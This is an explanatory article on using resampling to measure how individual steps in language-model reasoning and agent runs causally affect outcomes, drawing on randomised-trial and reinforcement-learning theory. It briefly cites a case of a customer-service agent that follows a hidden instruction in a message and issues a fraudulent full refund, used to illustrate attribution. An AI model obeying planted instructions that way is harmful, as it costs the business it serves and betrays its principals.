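# Estimating the Causal Influence of Individual Steps in Generated Text by Resampling

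## How a model generates text and what resampling does

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly by chance, so the same prompt can lead to many different texts. Resampling uses this variation to estimate how much one part of a text, such as a sentence of reasoning, influenced the final result. A researcher cuts the recorded text just before that sentence and has the model write the rest again many times. The researcher then repeats this with a cut just after the sentence and compares the two sets of results. If half of the continuations from the first cut reach a certain answer, and nearly all of those from the second cut do, the sentence made that answer much more likely.

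The method only requires that researchers can have the model continue from a text they choose, so they don't need access to the model's internals. They use it mainly on the reasoning that models write before answering a question, and on records of AI agents carrying out tasks with software tools.

### From a prefix to the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. To continue a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula turns these scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end.

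The prompt and everything generated up to a chosen point form a *prefix*. The prefix and a few settings determine the probabilities of everything that can follow. Resampling works because a model given the same prefix and settings again assigns the same probabilities to what comes next as it did when it first reached that point.

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one draw can change the answer. A model asked who the current British head of state is may start by writing "The current year is". If the next token is 2021, the answer will probably be Queen Elizabeth, and if it is 2024, King Charles. To use invented numbers, the model might give 2024 a probability of 50%, 2021 30%, 2023 15% and some unusual token the remaining 5%.

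Two settings change these numbers before the draw. The software divides the scores by the *temperature* before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a lower one shifts probability toward the tokens that were already likely. At 0.5, the probability of 2024 in the example rises to about 68%, that of 2021 falls to about 25%, and that of the odd token drops below 1%. At 0, the software always takes the most probable token.

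*Top-p* removes unlikely tokens altogether. The software keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, discards the others and scales up the remaining probabilities. With p at 0.9, the three years in the example stay because their probabilities add up to 95%, and no other token can appear. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues introduced this rule, which they called nucleus sampling, in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They had found that searching for the most probable text produced bland, repetitive writing, while drawing from the full vocabulary produced incoherent writing. They blamed the incoherence on tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together come up fairly often.

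Resampling results depend on these settings. In the example, lowering the temperature to 0.5 makes Queen Elizabeth a rarer answer even though the model is unchanged. Researchers therefore normally resample with the settings that produced the original text. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) used a temperature of 0.6, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) used 0.7, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) used 1.0, all with top-p at 0.95.

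### Why the same prompt gives different answers

The random draws explain most of the variation between answers to the same prompt. A single different token early on changes the prefix for every later token, so two texts that begin alike can become very different.

A model may not give the same text twice even at temperature 0, which in theory removes the randomness. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All of them began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the server varied. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers.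 Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which is sometimes enough to change which token ranks highest. When the company rewrote the code to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. This effect probably matters little for resampling at ordinary temperatures, since the draws are random anyway.

Users of commercial models also have less control over the draws than they used to. Anthropic returns an error when a user sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8. Its *Claude Platform release notes* for August 2026 list the removal of both settings from its Python library. Researchers can still draw many continuations from such models, but only with the provider's settings.

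### Reasoning and agent runs as sequences of steps

In *chain-of-thought* reasoning, a model writes out intermediate work before its final answer. This has greatly improved performance, especially in mathematics, and developers now train models specifically to reason this way. The resulting texts are long. The 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems that Bogdan and colleagues studied averaged 144 sentences, or about 4,200 tokens.

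A *step* is the piece of generated text whose influence the researcher wants to measure. It can be a single token (as in Bigelow and colleagues' work), a sentence (as in Bogdan and colleagues' work), or a paragraph. The *base trace* is the one recorded text under study.

An agent's run can be divided into steps in the same way. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment system. The natural step is an action, which returns an observation that the model reads before it chooses its next action. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) simulated the back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct inventory. The failed runs they selected for study averaged 66 steps.

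Resampling is more complicated for agent runs than for pure text. The model samples the actions, but the observations come from the outside world, which those actions may have changed. To restart a run in the middle, a researcher has to restore the state of that world, such as a database, as well as the text. Canale and Soulis do this by repeating all the earlier actions and checking that every observation exactly matches the original.

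### The basic procedure on one trace

Du and colleagues illustrate both the procedure and the reason for it with a model solving a competition geometry problem. The model wrote several hundred steps of reasoning before it reached the correct answer. At step 220 it wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. At step 305 it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. Both are routine self-checks, and a reader would have little reason to think one more important than the other.

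To measure the influence of step 305, the researcher cuts the base trace just before it, leaving the problem and the first 304 steps as the prefix. The model then writes n new continuations from that prefix, each running to a final answer. Each continuation is called a *rollout*, and this study used n = 50 per prefix. The researcher scores the *outcome* of each rollout using only its final answer, here with a 1 if it matches the base trace's answer and a 0 if it does not.

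The average score estimates the *prefix value*, V, which is the expected outcome score of rollouts from that prefix. Before step 305 it was about 0.52, or roughly 26 rollouts out of 50. The researcher then makes a second cut just after the step, so that the prefix now includes it, and samples another 50 rollouts. This time the value was about 0.94, or roughly 47 out of 50. The difference between the two values is the step's *advantage*, A, a term from reinforcement learning:

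A = V after the step − V before the step = 0.94 − 0.52 = 0.42

Step 305 led the model to make a sign error when placing a single point, which raised the chance of the final answer by 42 percentage points. The value was the same before and after step 220, so that step's advantage was zero. A step that makes the outcome less likely has a negative advantage. With 50 rollouts, these estimates can easily be off by several percentage points.

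The prefix after one step is also the prefix before the next, so each batch of rollouts can be used in two comparisons. Repeating the procedure along the whole trace gives a curve of values, which is often flat for long stretches. A position where the distribution of outcomes changes sharply is called a *forking point*.

The researcher has to choose whether to score a rollout on matching the recorded answer or on being correct. In the geometry example the two scores were the same because the recorded answer was correct. In a trace that ends in a mistake, a step can make the recorded answer more likely and the correct answer less likely, so its advantage is positive under the first score and negative under the second.

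### Why reading the text or looking at one sample is not enough

The influence of a step depends on what the model would have written without it, which the trace does not record. A sentence can look decisive even if the model would have reached the same answer without it. Du and colleagues tested whether language models could identify influential steps by reading. They gave four models a question, the full response and one step, and asked them to estimate the step's advantage. The best model did better than chance, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum possible given the noise in the rollout estimates. The models were fairly small, and the larger ones scored higher, so a stronger model might close part of the gap.

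Reading an agent's record can mislead in a similar way. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to grant a full refund. The agent decides to grant the refund in one step and issues it in the next, so the later step looks like the cause even though it only carries out the decision.

Generating one alternative does not show a step's influence either. If the chance of the recorded answer is 52% at some point in a trace and the next step has no effect, one rollout from before the step and one from after it will still disagree about half of the time by luck alone. If the step instead raises the chance to 94%, as step 305 did, the two rollouts will disagree about 48% of the time. A single pair therefore gives almost no information about the step's influence, and telling the two cases apart requires comparing proportions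 over many rollouts. Macar and colleagues make this argument against much of the research on how reasoning models work, which examines a single chain of thought or averages over a handful.

### Variations on the comparison

Some of the rollouts from before step 305 will raise the same doubt about point A, because the model was fairly likely to write it anyway, and this brings the two averages closer together. The *leave-one-out effect* avoids this by comparing the value with the step to the average value when the model writes any other step in its place. *Counterfactual importance*, a measure from Bogdan and colleagues, counts only replacements with a different meaning, and it compares the whole distribution of final answers instead of the chance of one answer.

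Researchers can also write the replacement themselves. Macar and colleagues call a text *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have produced it at that point, and *off-policy* if it would not have. A sentence written by a researcher is usually off-policy, and the model's response may reflect the oddness of the insertion more than the influence of the step it replaced.

The model rewrites everything after the cut, so a difference between two sets of rollouts is a *total effect*, which includes the effects of any later steps that the original step changed. The *direct effect* is the difference that remains when the later steps are kept as recorded. Rewriting also adds new randomness at every token. Reusing the base trace's random draws to generate the alternative, a technique called *common random numbers*, may reduce the differences due to chance.

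### Origin of the method

Du and colleagues cite *Math-Shepherd*, presented at a conference in August 2024, as a forerunner. In it, Wang and colleagues generated several completions of partial solutions to mathematics problems to score each step for training. In December 2024 Bigelow and colleagues adapted resampling to study individual texts. They went through GPT-3.5's answers token by token, substituted other probable tokens and regenerated the rest. In June 2025 Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to sentences rather than tokens in reasoning models, with 100 rollouts at each sentence. A 2025 system called AgenTracer replayed agent runs with a correct action in place of the original. In June 2026 Shah instead had the same model resample its own action and continue from there. Canale and Soulis added a control in October 2026, the *placebo replay*, which restarts a run from a step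 with its original action to measure how often the agent succeeds without any correction.

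## The causal quantity that resampling estimates

Statisticians define the effect of a treatment by comparing what happens to a patient who receives it with what would have happened to the same patient without it. Resampling fits this definition closely. The step corresponds to the treatment, the prefix corresponds to the patient, and the model's random draw determines whether that step or another one follows the prefix.

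### Steps as treatments

The statistician Jerzy Neyman first defined effects this way in 1923, for randomised experiments, according to *For objective causal inference, design trumps analysis* (2008). Donald Rubin extended the approach in 1974 to studies without random assignment of treatment. In *A Conversation with Donald B. Rubin* (2014), Rubin recalls Neyman saying he didn't really believe in drawing causal conclusions outside randomised experiments.

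In this framework, every unit, such as a patient, has a *potential outcome* for each treatment. The effect of a drug on one patient is the patient's outcome with the drug minus the outcome without it. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains, researchers can observe only one of the two, so they usually estimate an average effect over many patients, some of whom took the drug.

A researcher can restore a prefix exactly, which isn't possible with a patient. The researcher can continue the same prefix 50 times with one step and 50 times with other steps, which gives an average effect for that prefix alone. But each rollout shows only one of the two outcomes. If a rollout reached the recorded answer after step 305, the researcher doesn't see what the same random draws would have produced after a different step.

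Reinforcement learning adds a third quantity, Q, to the prefix value V and the advantage A. For a prefix s and a possible next step a, Q(s, a) is the prefix value after the step. The separate letter makes it easier to compare several steps at the same point:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of Q over every step the model might write there, weighted by each step's probability. The advantages of these steps, weighted the same way, therefore average to zero, so a step can have a positive advantage only if another possible step has a negative one.

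Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, connected the advantage to the work of Neyman and Rubin. Measuring an action's effect requires a baseline, and when there are many possible actions, it isn't obvious which baseline to use. They compared each action with what would normally happen under the agent's *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions. For a language model, the policy is the model together with its sampling settings. Shah uses the term "null intervention" for redrawing a step from the unchanged policy, because only the draw changes.

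### When the assumptions hold

The difference between two averages is a causal effect only under certain assumptions, usually consistency, ignorability, positivity and no interference between units.

*Consistency* means that the outcome observed after a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment. *Variance reduction in randomised trials by inverse probability weighting* points out that a randomised trial guarantees this because the treatment is well defined and the investigators control it. Resampling also meets the condition if the treatment is an exact sequence of tokens, because the model computes its next probabilities from the preceding tokens, whether it drew them itself or the researcher pasted them in. The assumption is less secure if the treatment is a kind of step, such as "doubting the coordinates of point A". The model can word that doubt in many ways, some of which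 may help more than others, so the estimate is an average that depends on how often each wording comes up. In agent runs, consistency also depends on restoring the external environment exactly.

*Ignorability* means that whatever decides the treatment has no other connection to the outcome. It often fails in medical records, because doctors give stronger drugs to sicker patients. Similarly, if a model writes "Wait" more often on hard problems, comparing reasoning traces with and without the word will make it look harmful. Resampling avoids this by keeping the prefix fixed, since the prefix contains everything that affects the model's choice of step except the random draw.

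Choosing traces by how they ended can distort averages over many steps, though it doesn't bias the estimate for any single step, because the new rollouts don't depend on how the trace was chosen. Bogdan and colleagues, for example, picked one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. Suppose the value at some point is 0.5 and the model is equally likely to write a step that raises it to 0.8 or one that lowers it to 0.2. The two advantages, 0.3 and −0.3, average to zero. But 80% of the traces that end correctly contain the helpful step, so the average advantage among correct traces is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.18. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) gives a general result of this kind: averaged over correct traces, the value rises steadily as the reasoning proceeds. A positive average in correct traces therefore doesn't show that the model's steps help on the whole, because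 the average over all traces is zero by definition.

*Positivity* means that every treatment in the comparison has some chance of occurring. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities never produces an exact zero, so in principle the model could write any text. Top-p sampling, however, rules some tokens out. With p at 0.95, it removes up to 5% of the probability at each token. The average sentence in the traces of Bogdan and colleagues is about 29 tokens long. If top-p removed the full 5% every time, about 77% of the 29-token sentences the model would otherwise write would contain at least one forbidden token. The real share is probably far lower, because one token often has nearly all the probability, which leaves little to remove.

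The recorded step always has a nonzero probability if the researcher resamples with the original settings. A researcher can also insert a sentence that has zero probability and let the model continue, but the result then describes a text that the sampler could never have produced. Macar and colleagues found that, in decision-making tasks, edits the model would not have written itself had small and unstable effects compared with resampling.

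Another way to secure positivity is to have software make the random draw instead of the model. In *Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026), the software stops the model at every paragraph break and picks the next paragraph's opening word, with equal probability, from a list of eight that includes "Thus", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Rare openings therefore come up as often as common ones. But the model then continues from openings it might rarely generate itself, so the results apply to this altered process and not to the model's ordinary reasoning.

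*Interference* occurs when one unit's treatment affects another unit's outcome, as when vaccinating one person protects a neighbour. Rollouts of pure text are separate computations, so interference is hardly a concern for them. Agent rollouts can interfere with each other, however. If two rollouts share a database and one refunds an order, the other may have nothing left to refund, so each rollout needs its own copy of the database.

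### Sequentially randomised trials

A trace contains hundreds of random draws, and each depends on the ones before it. Medical statisticians have studied experiments with this structure since the 1980s. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) gives the example of HIV patients who may receive a drug at two points in time. Whether a patient gets the drug at the first point is random. Before the second point, doctors check whether the patient's count of a type of immune cell is high. Whether the patient gets the drug at the second point is also random, with probabilities that depend on the first treatment and the cell count.

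Robins treated this as five trials, the original and a smaller one for each of the four combinations of first treatment and cell count. Everyone in a smaller trial has the same recorded history, so it is fair to compare those who then get the drug with those who don't. Cutting a trace creates the same kind of trial, with the prefix as the shared history.

Clinical researchers now run such trials. *Q- and A-Learning Methods for Estimating Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Schulte, Tsiatis and colleagues, 2012) describes a design, developed by Lavori and Dawson and by Murphy, that randomly assigns each patient a new treatment at every decision point. Q- and A-learning estimate quantities closely related to Q and A to find the best treatment for a patient with a given history.

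*Micro-randomised trials* of phone apps come closest to resampling. In these trials, an app decides at random, hundreds or thousands of times per person, whether to send a message such as a suggestion to go for a walk. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian (2025) defines the effect of one such decision on an outcome at the end of the study by changing that decision and leaving all the others to the trial's usual random rule. In the HeartSteps trial, Qian found that early suggestions did more for long-term habits than later ones, even though they were further from the final measurement.

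Resampling also changes one draw and leaves the later ones to chance. Older models from Robins fix the whole sequence of treatments or remove all the later ones. Removing the later steps would make little sense for a reasoning trace, because the trace would then have no answer. People can go through a trial only once, so Qian has to average over many histories, while resampling can repeat a single history as often as the budget allows. Qian also compares sending a message with sending none, but a model always writes something next, so the advantage compares a step with the mix of steps the model would usually write.

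### Adding up the advantages in a trace

When a researcher adds up the advantages along a trace, all the values in between cancel:

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_T₋₁) = V_T − V₀

Here V₀ is the value before the first step and V_T is the value after the last. By then the model has written its answer, so V_T is the score of the trace. The advantages therefore add up to the trace's score minus the score expected before the first step.

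Suppose a model starts with a 0.30 chance of solving a problem, and this value is 0.30, 0.70, 0.60 and 1 after four successive steps. The steps' advantages, or changes in value, are 0, 0.40, −0.10 and 0.40. They sum to 0.70, the total change from 0.30 to 1.

This limits the steps' total influence. If the recorded answer had a 98% chance at the start, the advantages add up to only 0.02. Individual steps can still have large effects, but only if others cancel them, for example when the model makes a mistake and then corrects it. The sum also doesn't guarantee a fair division of credit. Each advantage depends on the steps before it, so when two steps work only in combination, the second may receive most of the credit. Shapley values are one way to address this.

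The cancellation fails when something other than the model is random. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy lottery tickets. Their choices are equally good, but one wins a million dollars. To restore the sum, they add a term for the effect of each random event in the environment. They call the effects of the agent's actions "skill" and those of the environment "luck".

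The same applies to agents that use tools. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success and decides to run a web search. Averaged over the results the search might return, this decision raises its chance to 60%. The search happens to return an excellent page, which raises the chance to 90%. The decision to search therefore added 10 percentage points, and the luck of the result added the other 30. A researcher who compares only rollouts from before the action with rollouts from after the observation will measure 40 points and may credit the agent with all of them. Separating the two effects requires another set of rollouts that start after the action and run the search again.

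### Leaving out the recorded step

To get the leave-one-out effect, a researcher can correct the advantage for the chance that the model writes the recorded step again. Call the average value after any other step W and the probability of the recorded step p. V is a weighted average of Q and W:

V = pQ + (1 − p)W

Subtracting both sides from Q gives:

A = Q − V = (1 − p)(Q − W)

Since Q − W is the leave-one-out effect, it equals A / (1 − p).

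Suppose a model has a 70% chance of reaching the right answer after a certain step and a 50% chance after any other, and it writes that step 80% of the time. V is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.66, so the step's advantage is 0.70 − 0.66 = 0.04. Dividing the advantage by 0.2, the probability that the model writes a different step, gives a leave-one-out effect of 0.20, which is the difference between 70% and 50%.

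If a developer could make the model always write this step at this point, its success rate would rise from 66% to 70%. The advantage is this increase of 4 percentage points. If the developer could instead stop the model from ever writing the step, the rate would fall from 66% to 50%. The leave-one-out effect is the 20-point difference between the 70% with the step and the 50% without it.

The correction matters most for single tokens and for agents' actions, where one choice can be very likely. The exact wording of a long sentence usually has a tiny probability, so the two measures are almost the same. If the researcher also wants to leave out other sentences with the same meaning, p has to be the probability of the whole group, which can be much larger, and Q has to be the average over its members. The division also magnifies errors, so in the example an error of 0.05 in the advantage becomes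 0.25 in the leave-one-out effect. When p is 1, the effect is undefined because there are no other steps to compare with.

### What a zero advantage means

A step may have an advantage of zero because it is irrelevant, or because the answer was already settled. It may also help in some continuations and hurt equally often in others. The most misleading case is a step the reasoning depends on but the model would have written anyway.

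Du and colleagues illustrate this with a model that works out whether a logical expression is true or false. One step computes part of the expression, and the final answer depends on it. But the model is good at such problems, so if researchers cut the trace before that step, the model computes the same part again and still gets the right answer. The step therefore has zero advantage, even though it is logically necessary. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* makes the same point about a long multiplication that a model can do reliably but can't skip.

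Suppose the model gets that part of the expression right 99% of the time and then always answers correctly, and that a mistake there always leads to a wrong answer. Q is 1 and V is 0.99, so the advantage of getting it right is 0.01. The leave-one-out effect, with all correct versions grouped together, is 1. If the model never made the mistake, the advantage would be zero and the leave-one-out effect would be undefined. Resampling could not show that the step was necessary, because every sample would include it.

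Du and colleagues don't consider this a flaw, since a step that was certain to occur doesn't change what one could already predict about the answer. That is reasonable if the goal is to find which steps determined the course of a trace. But it would be a mistake to delete every step with zero advantage, because the model may still need some of them.

*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures necessity directly, using definitions adapted from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a correct answer would have been wrong if an incorrect version had replaced the step. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a wrong answer would have been right with the given reasoning. The step in the logical expression would have a high probability of necessity because a mistake there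 would make the answer wrong, even if the model rarely makes one.

These probabilities are harder to estimate than an advantage because they concern both potential outcomes of the same case. In the earlier example, the success rate is 70% after the step and 50% after the alternatives. If 100 series of random draws were each used once with the step and once without it, 70 would succeed with the step and 50 without it, but rollouts don't show how many would succeed both times. If all 50 are among the 70, the step turns failure into success in 20 cases. If only 20 are, the smallest possible overlap, it does so in 50 cases. Among the 70 successes with the step, the probability that the step was necessary is therefore between 29% and 71%.

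Robins and Greenland proved in 1989 that data on exposed and unexposed people have the same limitation, even when the comparison is fair. According to Richardson and Rotnitzky, Robins had become interested in causation when lawyers in workers' compensation cases asked whether it was "more probable than not" that a chemical had caused a worker's illness or death. In the example, even a million rollouts would not answer the same question about the step. Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by studying reasoning that leads to the right answer every time. All 100 cases then succeed with the step, so the share in which the step makes the difference equals the failure rate without it.

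Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, use necessity and sufficiency in a looser sense. They slightly change the numbers in a step, ask the model for its final answer immediately, and record how much the probability of the original answer changes. They measure necessity with the earlier steps intact, and sufficiency with the numbers in those steps changed too. A correct self-check may make no difference when the earlier steps are right but still fix the answer when they contain errors. An advantage would not measure this effect, because the prefix in a resampling experiment always contains the earlier steps as the model wrote them. However, the researchers introduce the errors themselves, and the model might rarely make them.

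### Choosing what to score

Bogdan and colleagues compare whole distributions of answers using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For each answer, they divide its probability before the step by its probability after the step, take the logarithm, and multiply the result by the probability before the step. The sum over all answers is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

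In the geometry example, step 305 raised the chance of the recorded answer from 52% to 94%. If all other rollouts gave the same wrong answer, the divergence would be 0.52 × ln(0.52/0.94) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.06) ≈ 0.69. A step that lowered the chance from 94% to 52% would have a divergence of about 0.43. Both divergences are positive, but the advantage is 0.42 for the first step, which helped, and −0.42 for the second, which did harm.

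Du and colleagues object that the divergence has no sign and that answers nobody cares about can influence it. Suppose the right answer has a 50% chance both before and after a step, but the chance of one wrong answer, 12, falls from 45% to 5%, while the chance of another, 15, rises from 5% to 45%. The advantage is zero, but the divergence is about 0.88, higher than for step 305. The estimated divergence is also infinite if an answer appears before the step but never in the rollouts after it, unless the researcher adjusts the counts.

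Whether the change from 12 to 15 matters depends on the purpose. It is certainly an effect of the step, and a researcher who wants to find every point where a trace could have gone another way should count it. The divergence is useful for that search. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues ignore the sign in their measure because they want to know how much the model uses a step, whether or not the step is right. The signed difference is better for explaining why a trace reached a particular answer, and it is much easier to read. Bogdan and colleagues plot the accuracy at each sentence because it is more intuitive than the divergence.

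When a trace ends in a mistake, scoring for correctness also gives different results from scoring for agreement with the recorded answer. Du and colleagues mostly use agreement and call the result *self-advantage*. Suppose a model starts with a 30% chance of giving the right answer and a 10% chance of giving the particular wrong answer it ends up with. The advantages add up to 1 − 0.10 = 0.90 when scored for agreement and 0 − 0.30 = −0.30 when scored for correctness. A step that leads the model from some other mistake to the recorded one can have a large effect on the agreement score and none on the correctness score.

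Correctness is the natural score for improving a model, and agreement for explaining what it did. Many tasks, such as judging who is to blame in a quarrel, have no correct answer, so the score must be agreement or a particular decision. With agreement, however, the researcher picks the target after seeing how the trace ended, so the trace's steps will have positive advantages on average, for the same reason that the steps of correct traces do.

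### Effects relative to the model's habits

Pan and colleagues describe a game in which a player repeatedly chooses between up, which gives a reward of 1, and down, which gives no reward. The choice has no effect on later rounds. The advantage of up is 0.5 for a player who chooses it half the time, but 0.1 for a player who chooses it 90% of the time. The action and its reward are the same in both cases, so one might object that the advantage measures the player's habits rather than the action.

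The advantage depends on both, but every causal effect depends on a comparison. *Forecasting Causal Effects of Interventions versus Predicting Future Outcomes* states that a treatment has an effect only relative to another treatment or a control. A new drug may do much better than a placebo but no better than the best existing drug. Like resampling estimates, the effects measured in micro-randomised trials depend on usual behaviour. Qian gives the example of an app whose messages lose their effect when sent in quick succession, so a single message will do less in a trial that sends many.

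Lin and Qian (2026), in *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome*, consider this dependence useful. App developers already have a rule for sending messages, and they can use an effect measured relative to that rule to decide whether to send a certain kind more or less often. The advantage similarly measures an action's effect relative to what a model already does. The player who already chooses up 90% of the time can gain only 0.1 per round by always choosing it, and this small gain correctly describes the action in that player's situation.

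The leave-one-out effect of up is 1 for both players because, with only two options, it doesn't depend on how often each is chosen. With more options, it does, because it averages over the other steps according to how often the model writes them. A researcher can remove that dependence by comparing two particular steps, but their values still depend on what the model does afterwards. For example, a self-check that catches a sign error has little effect on the final answer if the model would have caught the error ten steps later. The effect of a step on the final answer is therefore always specific to its prefix, to the model that writes and continues it, and to that model's settings.

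The objection is stronger when researchers compare models or apply results from one to another. The same correct step might have an advantage of 0.40 for a weak model and zero for a strong one that would have solved the problem without it, even though the step plays the same role in the argument. Du and colleagues raise a related concern about *Math-Shepherd*, in which one model continued from steps that another had written. Its scores measure how useful each step was to the model that finished the solution, which may differ from how useful it was to the model that wrote the step.

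## Comparison baselines and fixed random draws

An effect is a difference between two outcomes, so a researcher who has sampled rollouts from a prefix must also choose what to compare them with. To compute the advantage, the researcher compares them with rollouts from the next prefix. Comparing them with how a failed run actually ended, as someone investigating that run might, can make a step with no influence look as important as the step that decided the result.

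### A chain with two irrelevant steps

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates the problem with an invented agent run of four steps, numbered 0 to 3. Each step comes out as 0 or 1. Steps 0, 1 and 2 are coin flips. Step 1 represents the retrieval of a document, and step 3 represents a tool call that acts on it. Step 3 copies step 1 with probability q = 0.9 and does the opposite otherwise. Steps 0 and 2 affect nothing. The outcome is:

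y = w × (step 1) + (1 − w) × (step 3)

With w = 0.5, the retrieval and the tool call count equally. In the recorded run, the step values were 0, 1, 1, 1, so the outcome was 1.

Mahale measures a step's effect by redrawing that step and every later one, then subtracting the recorded outcome from the average new outcome. Redrawing step 0 replaces the whole run, so the average is 0.5 and the effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Step 1 has the same effect, because redrawing it keeps only step 0, which affects nothing. When step 2 is redrawn, the retrieval keeps its value of 1. The tool call copies that value 90% of the time, giving an outcome of 1, and otherwise the outcome averages 0.5. The overall average is 0.95, so the effect is −0.05. Step 3 gives −0.05 by the same calculation.

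Step 0 therefore looks exactly as important as the retrieval, and step 2 as important as the tool call. Mahale proves that the effects within each pair are equal on every possible run of the chain, so no effect-size cutoff can separate them. Redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, and the retrieval causes all of the change.

Comparing adjacent prefixes solves this. Mahale's paper doesn't include the calculation, but it follows from the definition of the advantage. The prefix value starts at 0.5 and doesn't change after step 0. It rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after step 2, and reaches 1 after the tool call. The advantages of the four steps are therefore 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05.

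Computing these numbers requires no extra rollouts. Each of Mahale's effects is the value before a step minus the recorded outcome of 1, so both calculations use the same averages. A step that affects nothing leaves the value unchanged, so its advantage is zero on every run.

### The point of commitment

Shah also compares rollouts with the recorded outcome, and notes that irrelevant early steps will show an effect because redrawing them also redraws the important step. Shah therefore uses a *point-of-commitment* rule, which selects the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point where redrawing could still rescue the run.

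In Shah's example of the fraudulent refund, the rule selects the step where the agent decides to grant the refund. By the time the agent issues it, a redraw almost always leads to the same action. In Mahale's chain, however, the tool call still has a 10% chance of coming out differently. Mahale applied the rule to 60 simulated runs, and it selected the tool call in all of them. A measure that held the random draws fixed selected the retrieval in 52.

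Mahale doesn't consider either answer wrong. The rule finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the other measure finds the step whose own action made the difference. A developer needs the first answer to add a final check before money leaves the account, and the second to understand why the agent was heading for a refund at all.

The step the rule selects also depends on the number of rollouts. In the recorded run, the tool call's effect is only −0.05. With 20 rollouts per step, the confidence interval would typically include zero, and the rule would move back to the retrieval. With 100, it would usually select the tool call.

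As with the advantage, a zero can also mean that the agent was certain to take the step, so Mahale recommends reporting, next to every effect, how often a redraw changes the action. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, found that some decisions by coding agents are effectively deterministic. At those points they force a different action and run it. This gives a comparison that redrawing can't provide there, but the agent would hardly ever have taken the forced action itself.

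### What would have happened in this run

Resampling the later steps shows what tends to happen after a step is changed. An investigator may want to know, more specifically, whether this run would have ended differently if one step had been different and everything else, including the random draws, had been the same.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, distinguish *interventional* from *counterfactual* questions using the example of a patient who took a drug and survived. The interventional question is how likely such patients are to survive without the drug, while the counterfactual question is whether this patient would have survived without it. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) applies the same distinction to text, where ordinary resampling answers interventional questions.

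With a language model, the luck is in the random draws that select the tokens, and software can save and reuse them. In *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) had a small open model write a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for the Golden Isle. She finds it, but the treasure vanishes and she ends up alone. They then changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again.

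With fresh draws, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original draws, the next sentence and the start of the one after it stayed the same apart from the name, but then the story changed, and Maeve used a wish to bring back her lost love. When the researchers deleted the word "trusty" from the description of the ship, only the last few words of the story changed. Across 4,000 edited answers to users' questions, reusing the draws also kept the new text closer to the original than fresh draws did.

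### The Gumbel-max method

Chatzi and colleagues use the *Gumbel-max* procedure to turn the draws into tokens. For each token in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds this number to the logarithm of the token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it.

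Suppose token A has a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.2 and 0.3. The totals are −0.31 for A and −0.62 for B, so the software picks A. If an edit earlier in the text changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the software picks A again with the same random numbers. If the edit instead changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7, the totals become −1.00 and −0.06, and it picks B.

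The first change illustrates a property called *counterfactual stability*. The method switches from the original token to another only if the edit made the other token more likely relative to the original. Top-p sampling can break this guarantee because a token may drop out of the set that can be sampled, but Chatzi and colleagues found that the new texts were still closer to the originals than texts generated with fresh draws.

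Starting the random number generator from the same seed isn't enough to reproduce the draws, because the model now reads the opening of the text instead of generating it, and so draws no random numbers for that part. The software therefore has to save the generator's state at every token. If it didn't, researchers can infer from the recorded text which random numbers could have produced it, but many sets fit, so they get a range of possible counterfactual texts.

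### Why probabilities don't settle the answer

Gumbel-max is only one way to draw from a set of probabilities. Other methods select every token equally often but give different counterfactuals.

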